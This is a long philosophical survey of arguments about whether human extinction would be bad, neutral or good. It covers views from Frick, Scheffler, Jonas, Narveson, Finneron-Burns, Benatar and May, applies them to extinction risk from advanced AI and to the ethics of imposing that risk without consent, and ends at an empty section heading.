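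The more serious difficulty is deciding what we are trying to preserve. In one of Finneron-Burns's cases, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman alive, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in each case, but she suspects most of us would say that humanity is over. In a similar case from Frick, each generation starts from scratch without knowing that any earlier one existed. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

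If humanity consists of human abilities and achievements, other beings with the same abilities could carry it on after the last person died, and its final value would give us no reason to preserve people. Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human beings who reason, have a culture and flourish. She draws on Bernard Williams's idea that it may matter *to us* that our own kind does these things, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe.

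Frick's claim is therefore narrower than it seemed, because the final value belongs to a flourishing population that remembers its past. A reason to preserve such a population is also a reason to prevent some futures in which humanity survives. The good of humanity can also conflict with the good of individuals. For example, we might extend humanity's lifespan by making everyone now alive poorer, and Finneron-Burns isn't sure how to weigh the two goods.

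### Projects that need a future

Samuel Scheffler starts from the lives of people who already exist. In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks each reader to imagine living to a normal old age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects readers to be horrified and to find that many of their activities have lost their point. A cancer researcher might not start work that would take fifty years to produce a treatment. People might also lose interest in political reform or writing books.

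Concern for children and friends who would die in the collision might explain all this, so Scheffler adds a case in which no one dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Scheffler thinks apathy and despair would still be widespread, and he infers that our confidence in the value of much of what we do depends on there being people after us. He also thinks we are less selfish than we suppose. All of us now alive will die, and most of us get on with things regardless. If the end of births would disturb us more than knowing this does, then in one respect the existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

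One reply is that humanity will end one day anyway. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy called Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler points out that Alvy is funny because people react quite differently to a distant end than to a near one. Susan Wolf, in a comment published with his lectures, asks whether people in the infertile world might be making Alvy's mistake, since playing a string quartet is still worthwhile even if nobody will play it in a hundred years. Her objection works well for music and friendship but much less well for cancer research, because a treatment is useless if there are no patients left when it arrives. So people still have a reason to want successors for the sake of the projects that need them.

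Our own projects might need only a few more generations to be safe. But those generations will have projects too, so somebody will be let down whenever humanity ends. People with a thousand years' warning might manage this by starting only what they could finish, so Scheffler's thought experiments seem compatible with a slow and orderly end. In a later book, as Fanciullo notes, Scheffler goes further and says that the value of humanity itself gives us reasons to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, provided people can flourish.

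### Unfinished business

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks that caring only about whether the things we are attached to last misses the feeling that humanity can't be over yet because we aren't done. If only their lasting mattered, each generation might as well hope that culture never changes. Chimpanzees live much as they have for millions of years, while humans took less than four centuries to get from discovering cells to editing genes.

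Knutzen's argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of collective project. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to it. Art, he assumes for the sake of illustration, has no such goal, so it makes sense to ask whether continuing art would be valuable but not whether finishing it would be. Extinction any time soon would prevent people from completing a project like science, or getting closer to doing so, which Knutzen thinks can be valuable in a way that merely keeping a project going is not.

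Only some worthy goals are reasons for humanity to continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it is not a reason to continue, because nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere is a reason, because we can do it only if humanity survives.

Knutzen uses two examples to distinguish meaning from wellbeing. He thinks finding a unified theory of the physical forces would obviously be meaningful even if scientific progress made future people no better off. He also imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the long future contains more wellbeing, but the shorter one seems more meaningful. If it is reasonable to be torn between them, meaning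 must count for something in its own right.

A critic might say that an achievement is pointless if it makes nobody's life better. Suppose people pass a light from hand to hand across a continent, making a pattern that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it and nobody gets anything out of taking part. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless, but replies that science differs because it aims at something worth having and can give meaning to the lives of those who take part. The reply is fair, but the more it relies on what science does for scientists, the closer it comes to counting their wellbeing.

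If people completed every project of the right kind, the argument from unfinished business would give them no reason to continue, and it would give no such reason to a species that had never begun any. Knutzen accepts that this would make the argument implausible as a complete account of why extinction is bad, and offers it as one part of that account. Completing every project might also take a very long time, since people can take up new ones and may never run out of things to understand about nature.

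### Sacrifices made by the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that a decision to go extinct would wrong past people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Those people are like early runners in a relay race, who share in the victory even if they aren't there at the finish. Extinction would wrong them, on this view, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

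Kaczmarek and Beard hold that when someone sacrifices more than anyone could have demanded, reasonably expecting a great good to come of it, the people who gain from the sacrifice wrong that person if they fail to promote the good it made possible. A doctor who died in 1900 after testing a vaccine on herself, hoping to protect children for centuries to come, would have made such a sacrifice.

Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. If it means that everyone who lives is safe from the disease, we have already given the doctor what she wanted, and this stays true if no more children are born. We fall short only if a child who is never born misses out on a benefit. Finneron-Burns says that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that such benefits exist. If she is right, their argument needs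 the premise about possible people that it seemed to do without.

She also doubts that we have a duty to make past sacrifices more worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, defend this duty as a kind of trust. The doctor entrusts us with what she has made possible, and we can betray that trust even though she is dead and will be no worse off. This partly explains where a duty might come from. But someone who gives a gift nobody asked for doesn't usually get to decide what the recipients do for the rest of time, and most people would think we had honoured the doctor well enough by using her vaccine.

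If there is such a duty, it has no obvious end, because each new generation would make the earlier sacrifices a little more worthwhile and would probably add some of its own.

### A world without moral agents

Hans Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) because technology had given people the power to end human life. He argued that we must act only in ways compatible with the permanent existence of genuinely human life. His reason was that humans are the only beings we know of who can be responsible for anything, and he thought our first responsibility is to make sure that responsibility doesn't vanish from the world. He didn't think we owe this to future people, because in his view people who may never exist have no rights.

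Jonas's rule about risk is stricter than an expected-value threshold. He thought nobody may risk humanity's existence to gain something, however good, though it might be permissible to do so to avert a comparable evil. In the inequality p < B / (B + L), a bigger benefit (B) makes a bigger risk (p) acceptable. Under Jonas's rule, a company couldn't justify even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by the hope of curing every disease with superintelligence, but it might have a better case if it believed humanity would otherwise die out.

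The weak point is the step from responsibility to survival. Even if only humans can have duties, it doesn't follow that they have a duty to make sure somebody exists to have them, because no duty would go unmet if nobody existed. Jonas argues that a newborn baby's helplessness is enough to show that we ought to look after it. This is convincing for a baby who already exists, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to have a baby.

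Toby Ord makes a related claim in *The Precipice*, which Finneron-Burns quotes. He argues that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, so if we disappear, the world loses its only force pushing towards what is best or just. His argument avoids Jonas's problem because it is about what moral agents can do. A world of wild animals would still contain a great deal of suffering, but nobody in it could see that this was bad and try to reduce it. A critic can reply that nobody could do wrong in such a world either, so whether moral agents are worth having depends on how they are likely to behave.

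The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that humanity would be *cosmically significant* if there were no other intelligent life in the universe. His reasoning is that if intelligent life has special value and exists only here, then most of what is valuable in the universe is on this planet. We don't know whether we are alone. And if astronomers discovered a civilisation in another galaxy, we would become less significant, but it is hard to believe that our extinction would become much less bad. Rarity seems at most to add to a value that humanity must have for some other reason. Still, a fair chance that we are alone is a reason for extra caution, because if we are, nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused our extinction.

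Jonas's imperative requires humanity to survive permanently, but Ord's argument supports its survival only as long as there are no other moral agents. Ord says that "humanity", as he uses the word, should include any new kinds of moral agents we create.

### A Christian case

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) draws three arguments from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. The arguments concern extinction that humans cause themselves, with no other intelligence taking over.

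Aquinas thought that our natural inclinations show us what God intends for us, and that having and raising children is one of them. Individuals may remain celibate, because the duty to procreate belongs to humanity as a whole. But if humanity wiped itself out, it would fail in that duty completely and irreversibly. Riedener adds that we would be guilty of pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Decisions about life and death belong to God, and in most scenarios we would have made an enormous one because we overrated our control over a technology. Aquinas also thought that humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know God, so for him a world full of flourishing societies differs in kind from one with a single lizard enjoying the sun, and not only in degree, as it does on the total view.

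Riedener argues that trusting God doesn't excuse us from guarding against extinction. Some believers may think a loving God would never let humanity die out, but Christians also trust God on the roads and still have to check their brakes. Aquinas sometimes permits us to cause harm that we foresee but don't intend, and others may point out that nobody who builds a dangerous technology intends extinction. But Aquinas also required the good we aim at to be in proportion to the harm, and the harm to be necessary for achieving it. Riedener suggests that our present course fails these conditions, as speeding over a pedestrian crossing to get to a faculty meeting on time would.

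He concludes that we have a duty not to cause extinction through lack of care, and that we can't make up for breaching it by giving more to the poor. This duty also has limits that a utilitarian's would lack, since we may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk of extinction.

Christians have disagreed about the premises. St Paul seems to have thought it would be best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil. Riedener thinks a secular version of the argument is possible, in which humans have a proper role to fulfil, limits to respect, and a special value. Much of this resembles Frick's view. But without God it is harder to see why an inclination to have children should oblige anyone to have them, and many people without that inclination seem to live good lives.

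The duty to procreate favours surviving for as long as nature allows. The prohibition on pride mainly rules out ending humanity ourselves. Riedener thinks failing to stop an asteroid would also be a large moral failure, though perhaps a less grave one.

### Weighing humanity against wellbeing

Most of these arguments claim that humanity's survival has some value beyond the wellbeing of future people, and Fanciullo asks how much. His argument involves an indefinite number of future people, but we can use a thousand. Suppose a life barely worth living has a wellbeing of 1, and a life barely not worth living has a wellbeing of −1. If all thousand people are at 1, survival seems better than extinction. If they are all at −1, he expects even believers in humanity's final value to agree that extinction is better. So if we change the lives from 1 to −1 one at a time, survival must at some point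 stop being better than extinction.

Suppose there are 1,000 lives, and each good life adds 1 to total wellbeing while each bad life subtracts 1. If only wellbeing counts, the verdict on whether humanity's survival is better than extinction changes when 500 lives are good and 500 are bad. If humanity's survival has an additional value of 200, the verdict changes when 600 lives are bad, because total wellbeing is then 400 − 600 = −200, which the additional value offsets. Fanciullo can't find a principled reason to set the additional value at 200 rather than 20 or 900.

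One response is that humanity has its additional value only if total wellbeing isn't negative. Fanciullo replies that this value would then make a difference only when good and bad lives were exactly balanced, which makes it rather trivial. Another response is that the two kinds of value can't be compared precisely. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater. Similarly, survival with slightly more bad lives than good might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But there must still be a point where survival becomes definitely worse, and Fanciullo thinks any such point would be arbitrary too.

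The charge of triviality seems hasty, because it concerns only *whether* survival is better than extinction. An additional value could also affect *how much* better it is. Suppose future wellbeing is worth 1,000, humanity's final value is another 5,000, and the benefit of building a superintelligence is 1,000. Leaving aside the harm to people now alive, if we count only wellbeing, the loss from extinction is 1,000 and any risk under 50% is tolerable. If we also count final value, the loss is 6,000 and the threshold falls to about 14%.

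Arbitrariness is a more serious worry, but it affects almost everyone who values more than one thing. Nobody can say how many headaches would be worth enduring to save the Parthenon, but few people conclude from this that the Parthenon is worthless. Fanciullo concedes that the right weight may exist even if we can't discover it, and that he hasn't shown views with additional values to be false.

Wellbeing explains more directly why endless misery would be worse than extinction, whereas Frick and Scheffler have to add that future people must flourish. But it can't explain why a trillion people living at once seems a poorer history than the same trillion spread over many generations, or why someone who sees no reason to create happy people might still be dismayed if the last school closed for lack of children.

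Humanity's final value, as Frick describes it, also doesn't grow with the population. It would be no greater if 10^58 people might one day live than if the population stayed at ten billion. Someone who relies on it therefore can't use the number of future lives to justify a near-zero tolerance for extinction risk. They would have to think humanity's survival is enormously valuable whatever the population, or agree with Jonas that nobody may risk extinction for the sake of a benefit.

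## The view that extinction is bad only for the people it harms

Someone who rejects the argument from lost lives may also doubt that humanity has any value beyond the people in it. They are then left with an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the harm that going extinct does to people.

### No duty to continue the species

Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would oblige us to have as many happy children as we can. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replies that this misreads the theory. He takes utilitarianism to require that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, but not that anyone create more people so that they can be happy. He thinks that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake.

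Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The reason is that a city of very happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average will go up, but the existing Fervians will be no happier, and they would be right to feel cheated. Narveson thinks we make the same mistake if we say that having a happy child increases the general happiness. Nobody else is happier (leaving aside effects on parents and others), and the child isn't happier than it was before, because it didn't exist then.

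This also explains why he thinks we have a duty not to create miserable people. A childless couple haven't failed to make their child happy, because no such child exists. But if they knowingly have a child who will be in pain all its life, there is a real person whose misery they could have prevented.

At the end of the paper, Narveson says he doesn't think a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without, at least on utilitarian grounds. We might prefer the universe with people, but he regards that as a matter of taste. He points out that we have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as possible so that we can keep them.

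The comparison with promises is more convincing about duties than about value. Few people think the world improves each time someone makes a promise and keeps it, but many think it improves when someone has a wonderful life. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, and admitted that he wouldn't know how to argue with someone who disagreed. Narveson takes this to show that no moral argument is possible here. But we might also not know how to argue with someone who denied that pain is bad, and we wouldn't conclude that the badness of pain is a matter of taste.

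### What we could justify to each person

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, not on behalf of a group or by appealing to impersonal values such as the beauty of a canyon nobody will ever see.

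Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing or allowing extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent a great many people from being born.
2. It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that contractualism admits only pain or death and psychological trauma as reasons against extinction. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person never exists, and so bears no burden and has no complaint. If possible people did have such complaints, we would be acting wrongly all the time, because a couple could conceive thousands of different children and would leave nearly all of them uncreated even if they spent their lives having babies.

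The loss of civilisation is an impersonal loss, so by itself it gives nobody grounds for rejecting a principle. People might grieve at the thought that science and music will end, but then the grounds for their objection are their grief, which counts as psychological trauma.

Impersonal values might still matter indirectly, by giving someone a personal reason to act. In Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, Crake tries to rid the Earth of people for the sake of the environment. Suppose his life would feel empty if he couldn't. Finneron-Burns answers that we must weigh his reason against everyone else's reason not to be killed, which is surely stronger. The same answer would apply to an engineer who felt that life would be pointless without the chance to build a superintelligence.

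Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think contractualists can take into account the people who would never be born. They borrow an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existing can be *good for* someone without being *better for* them than never existing. If we create someone, she will be glad to be alive, and this gives her a reason to reject a principle under which she would not have existed. They object that Finneron-Burns counts only burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They add that possible people's claims needn't be as strong as those of existing people, so failing to create someone needn't always be wrong.

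It does seem arbitrary for a theory about justifying ourselves to each person to count only burdens. But admitting weak claims from possible people would change the verdict on extinction less than we might expect. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time and don't add them up, so 500 trillion possible people with a weak claim to exist have no stronger objection than one of them. A woman who doesn't want children would have a much stronger objection to a principle that required her to bear one.

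### Childlessness, violence and painless death

Finneron-Burns's argument implies that nobody does anything wrong if everyone freely chooses not to have children and nobody suffers for it. But if an AI kills everyone violently, its victims have the strongest possible objections to any principle that allowed it. An objection doesn't always make an act wrong, since an attacker has a reason to object to killing in self-defence and we still permit it. But it is hard to think of a reason for allowing someone to kill eight billion innocent people that could outweigh their objections.

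Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone at the same instant, without warning. Nobody feels pain or fear, and nobody is left to mourn. An equivalence theorist can call this bad only if death itself harms the person who dies.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus thought death doesn't harm the person who dies. While we exist, death hasn't come, and once it comes we no longer exist, so there is never a time at which it is bad for us. If he was right, instant extinction would seem to harm nobody, and an equivalence theorist, who thinks extinction is bad only for the people it harms, would have to say there was nothing bad about it.

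Most people find it very hard to believe that death doesn't harm the person who dies. The usual reply is that death is bad for us because of what it takes away. A woman who dies painlessly at 30, and would otherwise have lived happily to 80, loses fifty good years. A loss can be bad even for someone who never notices it. If a letter offering someone the perfect job gets lost in the post, they are worse off even if they never find out. An Epicurean will point out that this person at least exists while missing out, so the example doesn't settle the matter. But we would need a very good argument to conclude that painless murder does its victim no harm, and the puzzle about when the harm occurs doesn't seem good enough.

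Equivalence theorists who accept that losing fifty years is bad for the woman need to explain why missing a whole life isn't bad for someone who is never born. They can say that the woman exists whether she dies at 30 or at 80, so we can compare how her life goes in each case, whereas someone who is never born has no life to compare. Even if Epicurus is right that painless death isn't a harm, a contractualist can say that people can reasonably object to a principle that lets others decide when their lives end.

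### How bad extinction by AI would be

Equivalence theorists can therefore condemn extinction by AI very severely, because more than eight billion people would die early. If they lost forty years each on average, the total loss would be more than 320 billion years of life.

Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear war, argued that we can't respond properly, in thought or feeling, to a catastrophe of this size. Psychologists have found a similar effect, which they call psychic numbing, where our sympathy for each victim shrinks as the number of victims grows. The difference between three and four deaths in a shooting feels much greater than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, though both are a difference of one death. Anders thought extinction would be bad for further reasons too, but equivalence theorists can still use his point. If their view seems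 to make extinction not bad enough, this may be partly because we fail to grasp how bad eight billion deaths would be.

Extinction could also cause suffering that other disasters don't. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, claims that catastrophes that cause extinction differ from others in kind and not just in degree. An equivalence theorist can accept this if the difference lies in what people go through. A dying parent can usually hope that the children will be all right. In humanity's last week, nobody could hope for that, and people who understood what was happening might feel a despair that survivors of ordinary wars and plagues don't feel. Scheffler's infertile world suggests that some of this despair could arise even if nobody died early.

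The suffering of the last people may even give us a reason to have children. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but he allows that creating some new people might be justified if shrinking the population in stages made the final generation's lives less miserable. Similarly, Narveson can think of only one case in which there might be a duty to have children, which is when existing people will suffer unless the population grows.

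### Exposing everyone to the risk

No AI company plans to kill everyone, so we also need to know when it is wrong to risk doing so. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks us to imagine being in a taxi with our two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. Any sane passenger would refuse if the driver offered to jump the gap, saving five minutes but with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

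Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release its model GPT-5. He notes that nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, that eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and that the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked the passengers. GPT-5 has since come out and the world hasn't ended, but people can still object to having been put at risk, just as the taxi's passengers could if they survived the jump.

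The taxi case is a little too easy, because the passengers gain only five minutes. Suppose one of them is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. She may beg the driver to jump, while her healthy daughter begs him not to. The choice about AI is more like this, because some people now alive will die soon without medical advances that AI might bring.

We can't object to every risk people impose without consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Nobody should stay at home for that reason. But driving differs from building superintelligence in several ways. The risk from any one journey is very small, and most people who bear it also benefit from travel. Governments set speed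 limits and require insurance, and voters can change the rules. After a fatal crash, people can still compensate the family and redesign the junction, but nobody would be left to make amends or improve safety after extinction.

With AI, a few companies decide whether to take the risk, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compensate. They make this decision again with each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases.

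Doctors may operate only if the patient consents. Häggström doubts that this rule can extend to projects that affect the whole world, such as the companies' work on AI, because hardly any could go ahead if each of eight billion people had a veto. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that without a veto it is misleading to speak of informed consent, since nobody can opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, though he saw nothing of the kind when he wrote.

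A vote would be much better than a decision by a company's board, but it wouldn't answer every complaint. Children and foreigners can't vote, though they would die too. A majority may vote for a new motorway even though some people will die on it, but it is less clear that it may gamble with the lives of everyone who voted against. Contractualists require a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, so the agreement of most people isn't enough.

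The people a developer puts at risk may also be the people who stand to benefit, but they don't all stand to benefit equally. Suppose success would give a sick woman of 80 another twenty years instead of one, and failure would kill her. At a 10% risk of failure, she can expect eighteen more years (90% of twenty), so the gamble is very good for her. Her great-grandson, who is ten, can expect 75 more years without AI and 80 if it succeeds. At the same risk, he can expect only 72, three fewer than without AI. The gamble would be good for him too if success extended his life enough, but the developer would have to show that such an extension was likely.

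A developer may have no right to take a gamble with AI without people's consent, even if the gamble is good for everyone. A surgeon can operate without consent on an unconscious patient who needs surgery, but not on a conscious patient who refuses, even if the operation would benefit her. People can likewise be asked whether they accept the gamble with AI, and some of them refuse.

However, the sick woman could object that she never consented to a ban either. This is a serious complaint, because a ban can harm people too. One response is that withholding a possible cure is usually less bad than killing someone. Another is that developers could often reduce the risk by waiting. If a year's more work would halve a 10% risk of death for everyone, the great-grandson has a very strong objection to going ahead now, even though his great-grandmother may die because of the delay.

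### An end that everyone chooses

Equivalence views look least plausible when extinction harms nobody. Suppose people stop having children, and machines look after the last generation so well that everyone in it dies old and content. An equivalence view implies that nothing about this is bad, and that a single headache in that generation would be worse than the end of all music, science and friendship.

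An extinction that harms no one is unlikely. Some people would want children and regret having none, and others would feel lonely as the schools and then the towns emptied. If a superintelligence had talked everyone into it, we might also doubt that they had chosen freely. But we can still ask whether extinction would be bad if it harmed no one.

Narveson could say that we would prefer humanity to continue but that this preference isn't moral. A contractualist can concede more, because Scanlon's theory is about what we owe to each other, and we can regret many things that wrong nobody. Someone could therefore believe that the last generation had done nothing wrong and still think it a great pity that there would be no more people. This position seems more comfortable, but it gives up the equivalence view of what is *bad* and keeps it only for what is *wrong*.

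A committed equivalence theorist might instead compare humanity to a mountain village whose young people all move away. We may be sad when the last house is empty, but we don't usually think anyone should have stayed for the village's sake, or that the world is worse if everyone is happier where they went. The comparison supports the equivalence view less than it seems to, because the villagers' children and songs carry on somewhere else.

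## Arguments that the end of humanity would be an improvement

Equivalence theorists think a world without people is in itself no worse than a world with them, while pro-extinctionists think it would be better. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing as firmly as anyone else. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a *dying-extinction*, in which people stop having children and the last of them die when they would have died anyway, from a *killing-extinction*, in which somebody cuts their lives short. He thinks only a dying-extinction could be acceptable. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", agrees. One pro-extinctionist group that does support killing is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group that has called for everyone to be killed.

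In Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May points out that living people have a great deal to lose by dying, whereas people who are never born have no lives to lose. So a pro-extinctionist can consistently think both that a superintelligence that killed everyone in a week would commit the worst crime in history and that the world would be better afterward.

### Absent pains and absent pleasures

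Benatar's main argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) starts from the claim that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is there to be deprived of it. Suppose a possible person would have a wellbeing of 5 in the first half of life and −1 in the second. If this person never exists, the absence of the pain is good and the absence of the pleasure isn't bad, so Benatar concludes that it is better for this person never to exist.

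Every actual life contains some pain, so the same reasoning applies to all of us, even to someone who had eighty wonderful years and one toothache. Benatar therefore doesn't need to show that most lives are miserable, though he also thinks people overestimate how well their lives are going. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

Part of the case for Benatar's asymmetry is that it would explain the procreation asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. Mogensen sets aside whether Benatar's claims about pain and pleasure are true, and objects that Benatar's conclusion follows from them only if a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry already have good reason to reject that principle, and Mogensen argues that Benatar does too. He compares three possibilities:

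| | First half of life | Second half of life |
|---|---|---|
| Never existing | – | – |
| Mildly pleasant life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

Benatar says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with some pleasure and no pain, such as the mildly pleasant life. But the mixed life seems better than the mildly pleasant one, because the extra pleasure in its first half more than makes up for the pain in its second. If so, the mixed life can't be worse than never existing.

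Benatar might reply that pleasure counts when we compare two lives but not when we compare a life with no life. Then the mixed life would be better than the mildly pleasant life, the mildly pleasant life would be as good as never existing, and never existing would be better than the mixed life. Some philosophers accept circular rankings like this, but they are a serious drawback in an argument for a conclusion that most people already find incredible. His other option is to deny that it can ever be worth suffering a little now for much greater happiness later, which would make it irrational to train for a marathon or go to the dentist.

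### Can happiness outweigh suffering?

Someone can reject Benatar's asymmetry and still think that suffering matters far more than happiness. *Negative utilitarianism* is the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering. On this view, a world with a trillion blissful people and one headache is worse than an empty world. Karl Popper suggested something like negative utilitarianism when he wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain, though he later disowned this reading.

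A more plausible version is that no amount of happiness can outweigh *extreme* suffering. If a child is tortured so that a trillion strangers can have slightly better holidays, their enjoyment doesn't compensate the child. Humanity's future will almost certainly contain some torture, so this version also seems to imply that an empty world would be better.

But we don't usually treat extreme suffering as infinitely bad. Someone who drives to a party accepts a tiny risk of burning to death for an enjoyable evening. Most of us also drive our children to parties, so a defender can't easily reply that we may take such risks only with our own lives.

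The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who in 1958 imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so it seems a negative utilitarian should regard whoever used the weapon as the saviour of mankind.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson noticed that Smart's argument leaves out other animals. Killing all humans would end human suffering, but it might not minimise suffering overall, since wild animals would go on starving and being eaten. Mogensen thinks Smart should have said that negative utilitarianism favours the extinction of every being that can suffer. This corrects the argument but doesn't make the theory easier to accept, because the weapon would have to kill those animals too.

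Knutsson also argues that rival theories face similar objections. Suppose a different weapon would painlessly kill everyone and put slightly happier beings in their place. The total view implies that this would be better. If a classical utilitarian answers that nobody may use the weapon because killing is wrong, a negative utilitarian can say the same about Smart's weapon. This is a good reply to the charge that negative utilitarians must approve of mass murder. But it doesn't cover deaths that nobody causes, so a negative utilitarian must still welcome an asteroid that would painlessly destroy all life.

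Most people wouldn't welcome human extinction, but nearly everyone can imagine a future bad enough to change their minds. Mogensen thinks any minimally plausible view must allow that extinction would be better if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible. The disagreement is therefore about how much misery happiness can outweigh, and negative utilitarians think it can outweigh little or none.

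Animal suffering also divides pro-extinctionists. Efilists ask whether humans, as the only beings who could intervene, should end the suffering of other sentient life before dying out themselves, even by killing it. According to *Introduction: Better never to kill?*, most antinatalists (people who think we shouldn't have children), including Benatar, find this abhorrent. But if such killing is wrong, a dying-extinction of humanity would leave nearly all the suffering in nature as it was.

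### What humans do to animals and nature

May thinks human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. It would be a tragedy because art, science and our capacity for wonder would disappear. It might be good because people devastate ecosystems through climate change, crowd animals out of their habitats, and breed vast numbers of them for short, miserable lives on factory farms.

To weigh these against each other, he asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare. His answer is that one innocent person would be too many. If a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, few of us would save the paintings instead of the visitors. He thinks that if a handful of human lives outweigh so much art, the torment of countless animals must outweigh everything humans bring to the planet, unless animals matter very much less than we do.

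Our refusal to kill an innocent person for the sake of *Hamlet* in the Shakespeare test doesn't show how much *Hamlet* is worth, because most of us think it wrong to kill an innocent person even to save several others. May also counts only culture and understanding in humanity's favor. If good lives add value, the happiness of future people should count too.

Writers also disagree about how much animal suffering there is to weigh against the good in human lives. In 2007 the United States produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat. One writer whom Mogensen cites calls their conditions "Dante-esque", because the birds never see the sun and spend most of the day lying in soiled litter. Two others point out that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter, and conclude that these farms don't cause suffering on a large scale. Even if that conclusion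 is too optimistic, it matters whether the chickens' lives are terrible or only slightly worse than no life at all. Mogensen notes that if we rank higher goods above simple pleasures and pains, the best human lives could outweigh any number of slightly bad lives.

Wild animals complicate May's argument further. Over about forty years, populations of land vertebrates fell by 28% on average and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. If wild animals have lives worth living, this is a great loss, and our extinction might reverse it. But many species produce thousands of times more offspring than can survive, so almost all die young. Some writers infer that nature contains more suffering than happiness. If they are right, people have prevented huge numbers of bad lives by destroying habitats, and our extinction would make things worse. The evidence is far from conclusive.

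Humans may also be the only beings who could ever reduce this suffering. People already vaccinate wild foxes against rabies, though mainly for our own sake, and our descendants might do far more. A sceptic will answer that people are just as able to make things worse. Without us, all suffering on Earth will end when the brightening Sun boils away the seas in one or two billion years, whereas human settlers could take animal farming to other planets. The argument then depends on how people will behave. May expects their treatment of animals to stay as bad or get worse, but even he would presumably rather people closed the factory farms than died out.

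Whether human extinction would be an improvement also depends on what else dies. In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, Crisp notes that the catastrophes people now fear might end all sentient life, not just human life. A superintelligence that used up the whole surface of the Earth would end both factory farming and the suffering of wild animals, while a virus that killed only humans would end factory farming but not suffering in the wild.

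Some environmentalists believe that species and ecosystems matter in their own right, regardless of how animals feel. Paul Taylor wrote that the community of living things would probably greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" Mogensen observes that Cohen's conservatism, which seemed to support keeping humanity, can also count against keeping it. Over the last 500 years, vertebrates have been going extinct at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. People who fear that AI will treat us as we treat other species are admitting that we already threaten those species in that way. However, a conservative who values both humanity and the rainforest has a reason to stop people from destroying the rainforest, and doing so doesn't require human extinction.

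### Extinction as the cautious choice

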